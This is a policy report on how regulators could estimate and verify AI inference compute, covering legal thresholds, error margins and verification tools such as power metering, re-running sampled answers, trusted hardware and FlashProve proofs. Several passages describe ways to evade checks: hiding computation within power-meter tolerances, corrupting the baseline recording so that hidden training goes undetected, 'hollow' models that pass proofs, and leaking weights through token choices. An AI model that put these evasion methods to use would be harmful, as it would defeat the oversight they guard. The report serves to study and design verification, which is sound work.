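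The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models includes a form where providers report the inference compute, in FLOP, needed for a task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describe the hardware. An entry of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for that task would imply about 100 billion active parameters. Outsiders have to guess the active parameter count more often than any other number. The entry wouldn't show how many tokens the company serves in total.

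US laws mostly use training compute to decide who is covered. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power it uses for training. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

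*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. In its July version, which Trahan has since revised, a developer's basic duties began on the day a training run passed the compute threshold, according to the forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. The regulator could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

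The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that might limit some inference. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published on 19 November, lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but no compute limit. A later discussion draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to observe bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and it could include the inference a lab uses when its own models write code or run experiments. Inference used to answer customers would be harder to describe that way. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

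Limits on computing *capacity* cover inference indirectly, because they apply to chips regardless of their use. The revoked executive order set one for clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used the same speed to define a covered data centre. Its definition didn't specify a number format, which greatly affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only 10,000 GB200s at 4 bits. The H100s would need roughly 150 megawatts and the GB200s about 19.

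| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Coverage of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk threshold | In force | Only some inference before release, such as generating training data |
| EU AI Act, documentation duties | In force | Energy use; the voluntary form also has a field for FLOP on a sample task |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | None in the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Indirect, through cluster capacity |
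| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | None in the threshold |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | No known limit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly inference used to develop models |

### How inference weakens a training threshold

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as five times as much pretraining. The studies behind it suggest the pretraining figure could be anywhere from three to ten times.

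In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The range in the underlying studies would put the equivalent between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. Across that range, a model below both the EU and US thresholds would perform at least as well as one at the US threshold.

The extra inference would be affordable for a few important tasks. In Epoch AI's GPT-4o calculation, an ordinary answer takes about one H100-second. An answer that used ten thousand times as much compute would take 2.8 chip-hours and cost about $6 at $2 an hour. But a billion such answers a day would use 125 gigawatts, about 25 times the average power Google used in 2025. A training threshold is therefore more likely to miss a rare, inference-heavy use of a small model than a mass-market service that uses this much compute for every answer.

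Ord acknowledges that extra inference eventually stops helping. In early 2025, many methods plateaued, so a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't have made good use of 100,000 times the compute. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and labs were improving their methods quickly.

Researchers disagree about how much this undermines training thresholds. In Ansari's survey of the debate, Hooker rejects the idea of a stable relationship between training compute and risk, while Pistillo and colleagues still find thresholds practical if regulators add capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues give the most technically detailed defense of the EU approach, but they limit their framework to training and call enforcement for inference an open problem. Ansari concludes that a training threshold is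 useful for initially screening models but can't regulate what happens after release. That seems right, because a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train deserves attention even if some smaller models do too.

Adding inference to the threshold would create a different problem, because the rule would then depend on how someone uses a model. Ord points out that a training threshold regulates only the dangerous object itself. Under a combined threshold, the same model could be legal for a student asking short questions and illegal for a company that let it reason for a day. Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but warns that this would complicate the rules. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

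Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though the largest Claude models may have used more than that. backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

Some proposals use a measure other than compute. Kaplan describes one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which labs would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. But pretraining loss would also miss what a finished model gains from longer reasoning.

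### What a regulator could use an inference figure for

The quantity a regulator needs and the error it can accept both depend on the purpose. The tolerances below are rough judgements, and no law sets them.

| Use | Quantity needed | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reporting | Mean energy per query for each model, or annual energy per company | A factor of 2 to see whether AI is a large item; about 10% to follow yearly changes |
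| Spotting large deployments | Chips or power per site; total compute per company | A factor of 3 to 10, if an inquiry follows |
| Limiting total inference | FLOP or chip-hours per company over a set period | 10 to 20% near the limit |
| Limiting internal AI research | Share of each company's compute that goes to each purpose | A few percentage points |
| Checking an international agreement | Chips and their use at every site, declared or not | 10 to 20% at declared sites; no undeclared site above the agreed size |

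For energy reporting, companies could meet the 10% standard by reading their own meters. Outsiders can't, but they can often meet the looser standard for a company's total, especially if the company publishes its electricity use.

Outside estimates are best suited to spotting large deployments, because a mistake leads only to an unnecessary inquiry. A government might want to know, for example, which companies could run a new model on millions of tasks at once. Ord regards the number of copies that can run at once as an important measure of a model's immediate impact. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

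Ord notes that companies can spread inference over many locations more easily than training, so a search for the largest data centres could miss a big service. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to require cloud companies to identify customers who use large amounts of compute for AI development. Ansari thinks the same idea could apply to inference but would be harder to operate, because providers would have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests. Monitoring individual queries would also intrude on users' privacy more than monitoring training runs.

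Enforcing a limit on internal research requires knowing how a company divides its compute, as well as the total. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest slowing AI development by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to serve customers. Another 25%, say, would go to safety research whose code and results the companies publish. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares.

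Public accounts could reveal a clear failure to meet the 70% minimum. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that serving customers took about 27% of its compute spending. Even twice that share, about 54%, would fall well short. The accounts would be much less useful for a company that claimed 72%, because a small change in how it classified staff use or free users could move its share below 70%.

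Companies could also report the breakdown themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in such a breakdown to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead them. That would easily distinguish the two cases in their illustration, where capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. But a 6% error might be too large for the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, which Dean and Larsen co-wrote, because its two minimums leave only 5% of compute for everything else. If the 6% is a share of total compute, secret capabilities research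 could use more than that 5% without auditors being sure of it.

International agreements could require the most demanding checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give compute thresholds. Two would prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Licensing or monitoring would start much lower, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in one proposal, 10¹⁸ in another and 16 H100s in a third.

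One GB200 rack performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 4 bits, which could put it at seven times the 10¹⁷ threshold. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that together draw at most about 20 kilowatts. Neither would stand out in a satellite image or a company's electricity bill. An outside estimate of a known data centre's compute could be accurate to within 20% and still not help anyone find equipment this small.

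### A worked example

Suppose a law limited each company to 10²⁶ FLOP of inference a month, roughly what 390,000 H100s would perform running all month at 10% utilisation. Suppose also that a regulator's estimate had the same error as the budget for a single answer, with a 90% range of a factor of 4.5 either way.

The range leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is less than the estimate divided by 4.5. The regulator can therefore be 95% certain of a breach only if the estimate is at least 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4.5 times the limit. To be equally certain that a company had complied, the regulator would need an estimate below 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate falls between those two values, which differ by a factor of 20, the regulator can't be 95% certain either way.

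The next table gives the chance of a breach for different estimates, assuming that the error is log-normal and the regulator has no other information.

| Estimated FLOP a month | Multiple of the limit | Chance that the company exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.22 | 5% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | 22% |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 50% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 78% |
| 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 | 95% |

A company could go well over the limit without much risk of the regulator proving it. If it used twice the limit, the chance of an estimate high enough to prove a breach would be only about 19%. At 4.5 times the limit, the chance would be 50%, since the estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high. The company would have to use about 20 times the limit for the chance to reach 95%.

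Better information would narrow the zone quickly. The second row below uses the error that remains when an outsider knows the token counts and utilisation exactly. The third row illustrates what good metering might achieve.

| Error factor | Estimate needed to prove a breach | True use at which proof is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 times the limit | 20 times |
| 2.1 | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
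| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Lawmakers could set the limit far below the level they consider dangerous, so that regulators could prove a breach before a company reached that level. With an error factor of 4.5, the limit would have to be a twentieth of the dangerous level, which would restrict many companies that posed no danger.

The standard of proof should depend on what the regulator plans to do. Requiring a 95% chance of a breach makes sense before a large fine, but a regulator could reasonably request a company's records at a 22% chance. In this example, a 22% threshold would mean requesting records from every company whose estimated compute is at least half the limit. An estimate with a large error can still help a regulator decide whom to inspect.

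### When a company gains by appearing smaller

These probabilities assume that errors are accidental, so some of them cancel. But a company that would face a limit or a fine for using too much compute has a reason to make every piece of evidence suggest a lower figure.

A company could roughly halve the estimate by making each of the four inputs in the error budget look 20% more favourable to it. The regulator would then have a 95% chance of proving a breach only if the company exceeded the limit about 40-fold, instead of 20-fold. The regulator's stated error range would not change, because it reflects uncertainty about the inputs and doesn't account for deliberate distortion.

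A compute limit would also make agreement between methods less reassuring, because the same company sets its prices, affects response times through how it runs its service, and publishes its own energy figures, so it could skew all three. A record of accurate estimates from years without a limit wouldn't show that the methods still work, since companies had less to gain then from misleading anyone about their total compute.

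Whether a company would want its inference compute to look large or small depends on the rule. Under a cap on total inference, it would want its service to look small. If it had to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers, it would want that service to look large, and might classify some of its own research as customer use. A regulator would therefore have to consider whether each company benefits from a high or low estimate before deciding which errors to worry about.

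Evidence is more reliable when a false figure would hurt the company elsewhere, as with the accounts in a share prospectus. A regulator could compare those accounts with records from chip sellers and electricity suppliers. However, these sources mostly cover totals, not how much of the computing went to customers.

Even methods that rely on access to the company can fail when it doesn't cooperate. Dean and Larsen consider their basic logging method too weak to verify a slowdown without extra safeguards. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference and found that suppliers already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself, which is the case an international agreement would most need to cover.

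## Evidence that requires access to the lab or its chips

Most of the error in an outside estimate comes from token counts, model size and utilisation. A lab records all three, so a regulator could ask for them but would then need a way to check the answers. The table lists the options, roughly in order of how much they interfere with the lab's work. The entries on cost and maturity are rough judgements.

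| Evidence | What it shows about inference | Cost | What the lab reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited disclosure | Tokens and chip-hours, as the lab records them | Low | Totals and model sizes, to an auditor | Routine for money, new for compute |
| Chip registry and cloud records | The most a company could compute; chip-hours rented | Low | Where its chips are and what it rents | Feasible now |
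| Site power meter | Roughly how many chips are running | Low | The site's load over time | Standard equipment |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips; whether meters are genuine | Staff and travel | Layout and hardware | Routine in other fields |
| Network monitoring | How much text leaves; which chips work together | Moderate | Traffic patterns, perhaps contents | Early designs |
| Re-running sampled requests | Whether the declared model wrote the answers | A little extra computing | Weights and prompts, to the checking machine | Tested on small open models |
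| Trusted hardware | Which software ran | Low once installed | Fingerprints of the software | In commercial use |
| Cryptographic proof | That particular weights produced an answer | 70 to 95 times the chip time | Almost nothing | Research prototype |

### Records, registries and inspectors

An auditor can read token counts from a lab's billing system and chip-hours from its job scheduler. Invoices are better evidence than the lab's logs, because customers would object to paying for tokens they didn't use. But a lab's own staff use isn't invoiced, so the auditor has only the logs for internal inference.

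A chip registry, which records who owns each chip and where it is, sets an upper limit on what a company could compute. Under the earlier example of a law that allows 10²⁶ FLOP of inference a month, a company with fewer than about 39,000 H100s couldn't exceed the legal limit at 16-bit precision even if every chip ran at its maximum rate all month. At 8-bit precision, the threshold is about 20,000. The regulator could rule out companies with fewer chips using the registry alone.

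Labs such as Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a regulator would also need cloud companies' records of how many chip-hours each customer used. Neither source separates inference from training.

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the registry and check that nobody has bypassed the meters. They can inspect a random sample of racks rather than all of them. If 1% of racks differ from the registry, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would also see the building's layout and security, which a lab may mind more than the cost of the visit.

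### What a power meter can rule out

A site's electricity use is hard to convert into FLOP, even with a perfect meter. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation this allows:

hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

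Suppose a company declares 100 operations, each of which could legitimately use 1 to 1.5 units of energy. If the company uses only 1 unit for each, the declared work takes 100 units, but the inspector has to accept any reading up to 150. The company can use the other 50 units to run 100 hidden operations if each takes half a unit in a lower-precision format. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have free.

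For Nvidia's A100, the upper limit on hidden computation was 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Real schedules might not reach that limit, but an adversarial one hid at least 0.41 times the chip's maximum in the declared format. With the most restrictions added, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 times that maximum.

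Even a limit of 0.059 of the chip's maximum may be too loose for inference, which often uses only about 10% of that maximum. If the same limit applied to a service running at 10%, the hidden work could be more than half as large as the declared work.

Meters on individual chips can show what kind of work is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A statistical model fitted only to the idling and inference data flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

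The model raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across chips instead of following up each alarm. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the test used a model with only 168 million parameters.

The bigger weakness is the recording of declared work that sets the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of that recording cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. False alarms didn't increase, so the inspector would have had no warning.

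Kimpson also summarises two 2026 studies that trained detectors to distinguish training from inference, using labelled examples of each. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU. One disguised form of fine-tuning reduced detection to between 48 and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's study and to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98% by adding a test that looks for each update to the weights.

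All these detectors look for training hidden among inference. A company that served twice as many requests as it declared would probably not trigger them, since the extra requests would look like the declared ones.

### Network traffic

A site's outgoing traffic limits how much text it can deliver. A token is about four bytes, so 100 megawatts of GB200 racks serving Kimi at the measured 50 tokens a second per user would send out about 300 megabytes a second. A site that sends a tenth of that is probably not serving text to customers at full load, although compression would let it fit more text into the same traffic. This check misses hidden reasoning and internal inference because neither leaves the site.

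Traffic on the network links inside a data center shows which chips work together. Large training runs exchange updates across many servers, whereas the traffic for each copy of a model that serves customers can mostly stay within its own group of chips. Monitoring devices on these links could also record requests in a log that the lab can't edit later. A comment on *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* suggests sampling the links at random so the operator can't predict which link the inspector will read or when.

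### Re-running a sample of answers

An inspector who has the requests and answers can test whether the declared model really wrote them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method that needs only the tokens and the provider's random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. In an audit, it would work like this:

1. The provider declares the model, number format and sampling settings, and fixes its log of requests, answers and seeds.
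2. The inspector picks entries from the log at random, after the provider can no longer change it.
3. A trusted machine with a copy of the weights reads each prompt and its answer in a single pass.
4. At each position, the machine scores every possible next token, adds the random numbers that the seed generates, and finds the token with the highest total.
5. If the provider's token is the same, the discrepancy is zero. Otherwise it is the gap between the two totals.
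6. The inspector averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs of the same model.

Step 3 takes little time because reading text is typically three to five times as fast as generating it. Checking 1% of answers would add only 0.2 to 0.3% to decoding time, plus the time to reread the prompts.

If the sampled answers pass, the inspector can calculate the compute required for the logged tokens at two FLOP per active parameter per token. This total excludes any requests the provider left out of the log. The test would not detect those omissions, so the inspector also needs evidence from the network or the chips that the log is complete.

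### Why honest chips give different answers

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In the common bf16 format, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back to 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips add up thousands of numbers for each token, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests can also affect which experts process a token.

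These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

The inspector feeds the provider's own answer back in, so one changed token doesn't alter everything after it. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens then matched exactly. The remaining mismatches are mostly near-ties, whereas a different model produces larger gaps.

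The next table shows how many tokens the method needed to detect various changes at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the model's choices are.

| Undeclared change | Two models with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B, with two types of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored at 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 | Up to a few thousand |
| Cache stored at 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
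| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Not reliably detected |

Changes to Qwen3-30B are harder to detect because honest runs on A100s and H200s already differ so much. When the inspector used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Using the same setup could be awkward for a lab like Anthropic, which uses several companies' chips, because the inspector would need a matching machine for each.

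If the provider also sends compressed copies of the model's internal activations, the inspector can detect 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. But those activations show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

Software can also remove the differences by forcing a fixed order of addition, which makes results identical on the same hardware but slows the chips. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps ordinary fast decoding, checks the tokens before users see them, and goes back to redo them when a check finds a mismatch.

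A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for large samples. If a provider used a cheaper model for 1% of requests and the inspector tested 300 answers, the sample would contain about three substituted answers, and the rest would cause about three false alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with a running score that combines evidence from many responses. The score rises when mismatches are more common than expected from honest traffic. If the provider is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the inspector watches. This limit holds only if the honest traffic used for calibration resembles the traffic being monitored.

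### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run software in a protected area and sign a certificate, called an *attestation*, that identifies the code. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), a user can check the certificate before sending a prompt, and auditors can review it later. Companies developed this technique to protect users' privacy, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it.

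A certificate measures compute only if the approved software also counts tokens or chip-seconds and signs the total. This would require certified monitoring software and tamper-resistant access to chip counters, and Kimpson and colleagues say neither exists yet. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a rival government may not be willing to do.

Trusted hardware doesn't remove every security risk either. Miller describes a recent test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone used them. The routing service OpenRouter then cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs only on trusted hardware. Three is a small sample, and Miller doesn't say the hardware itself failed.

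### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof would let an inspector check that an answer came from a particular set of weights without seeing the weights or trusting the lab's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a system for this called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that matches only one exact set of weights. It can then prove that those weights generated a particular answer. The proof is a *zkSNARK*, a compact file that anyone can check but that reveals nothing else about the weights.

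*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Proof size for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
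| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, no GPU |
| Chip time compared with ordinary inference | 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens when it processes requests in batches, though the two tests may have used different hardware.

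Proving every answer would still take far too much energy. Assuming Epoch AI's figure of 1,050 watts per chip, a 1,024-token request would take about 2.7 Wh to prove, compared with about 0.04 Wh to run. But a provider can produce proofs afterwards, so an inspector could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers came from the wrong model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and proving all 300 would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

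Requests can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out most agent sessions. The proofs also don't show how many other requests the provider served. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little compute. A company that had to devote a minimum share of its compute to customers might use such a model to overstate how much work its chips did.

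The software needs more checking. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists ways regulators could use FlashProve, including to confirm that hardware is serving inference and that providers serve only approved models. FlashProve is a research prototype for now, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

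### Proposals for checking an agreement

Under Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs, the chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the chips' owner would keep enough records to prove how training produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unrecorded chips. The design suits training better than inference, because a snapshot shows which model was in memory but not how many tokens it generated.

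Baker and colleagues' 2025 report instead proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one fails. The layers rely on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Kimpson notes that Baker and colleagues would run permitted work on the inspector's own hardware to record its power patterns. That would stop the operator from corrupting the recordings, but the patterns might differ from those of the operator's chips.

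*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford Martin School report, examines which agreements states could verify under pessimistic assumptions. It identifies workable approaches for some, including ways to check computations without revealing their contents. Rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. An agreement on large data centres is easier to verify because the equipment stays in one place and inspectors can install monitors there.

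Audits and a chip registry could be enough for many domestic rules, because a national regulator can demand records, question staff and punish false statements. States that don't trust each other have a much stronger reason to pay for re-running computations or for cryptographic proofs.

### Secrecy, undeclared chips and feasibility

Labs have good reason to resist re-running, because it requires a machine that holds their weights and their users' prompts. That machine could be kept isolated inside the lab and allowed to report only whether each batch passed. A thousand such reports would reveal at most a thousand bits, while the weights can fill a terabyte. Both sides would still have to trust that the machine had no hidden way to send data out.

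The same checks can help a lab protect its weights. A hacked server could leak the weights by encoding pieces of them in the tokens it chooses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) finds that re-running answers would slow such a theft at least 200-fold in one test, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A lab might therefore want much of the equipment for its own security.

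None of these checks covers chips that inspectors don't know about. How much this matters depends on the rule. Hiding 10²⁵ FLOP of inference a month, a tenth of the limit in the earlier example, would take about 39,000 H100s at 10% utilisation and about 41 megawatts. Electricity records or satellite images could plausibly reveal a site that large. With GB200s running at 4 bits, the same amount of inference would take only about 3,900 chips and 7 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide. Chip registries and sales records therefore become more important as chips improve.

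The tools may also not be ready in time. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) reports that they can't be deployed yet. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* responds to doubts that verification is feasible by pointing to nuclear verification, which also required years of research and once looked impossibly hard. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it benefits from this argument, but it calls for an independent team to attack the systems and publish any failures. *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that early research can reduce the cost and security concerns of a later agreement.

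### How outside estimates help inspectors

Outside estimates can help inspectors find inconsistencies in a company's records. Suppose a lab declares that one site processes a trillion tokens a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, while the site's scheduling records show 100,000 H100s busy all day. The declared work takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which needs about 23,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. If that utilisation could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the work needs about 8,000 to 70,000 chips, which is still fewer than the records show in use.

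At least 30,000 chips are then doing something else. They may be running ordinary research, but inspectors know which jobs to ask about and which servers to visit. If the declared work had needed 60,000 chips, the same error range would have included 100,000, and inspectors would have had no reason to look further based on the estimate.

Response times can show that a lab has declared too many active parameters, because the delay before the first token limits how many a model can have. A lab might declare a trillion to overstate the share of its compute that it spends on customers. If its servers processed long inputs too quickly for a model that size, anyone with an account could show that the figure was wrong.

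Auditors can also use prices and accounts to decide what to check first. If a lab's accounts suggest that a much smaller share of its compute goes to customers than the lab reports, an auditor should start with how the lab classifies internal use. Inspectors should also visit some sites at random, because a company that knows which discrepancies attract attention can try to avoid them.
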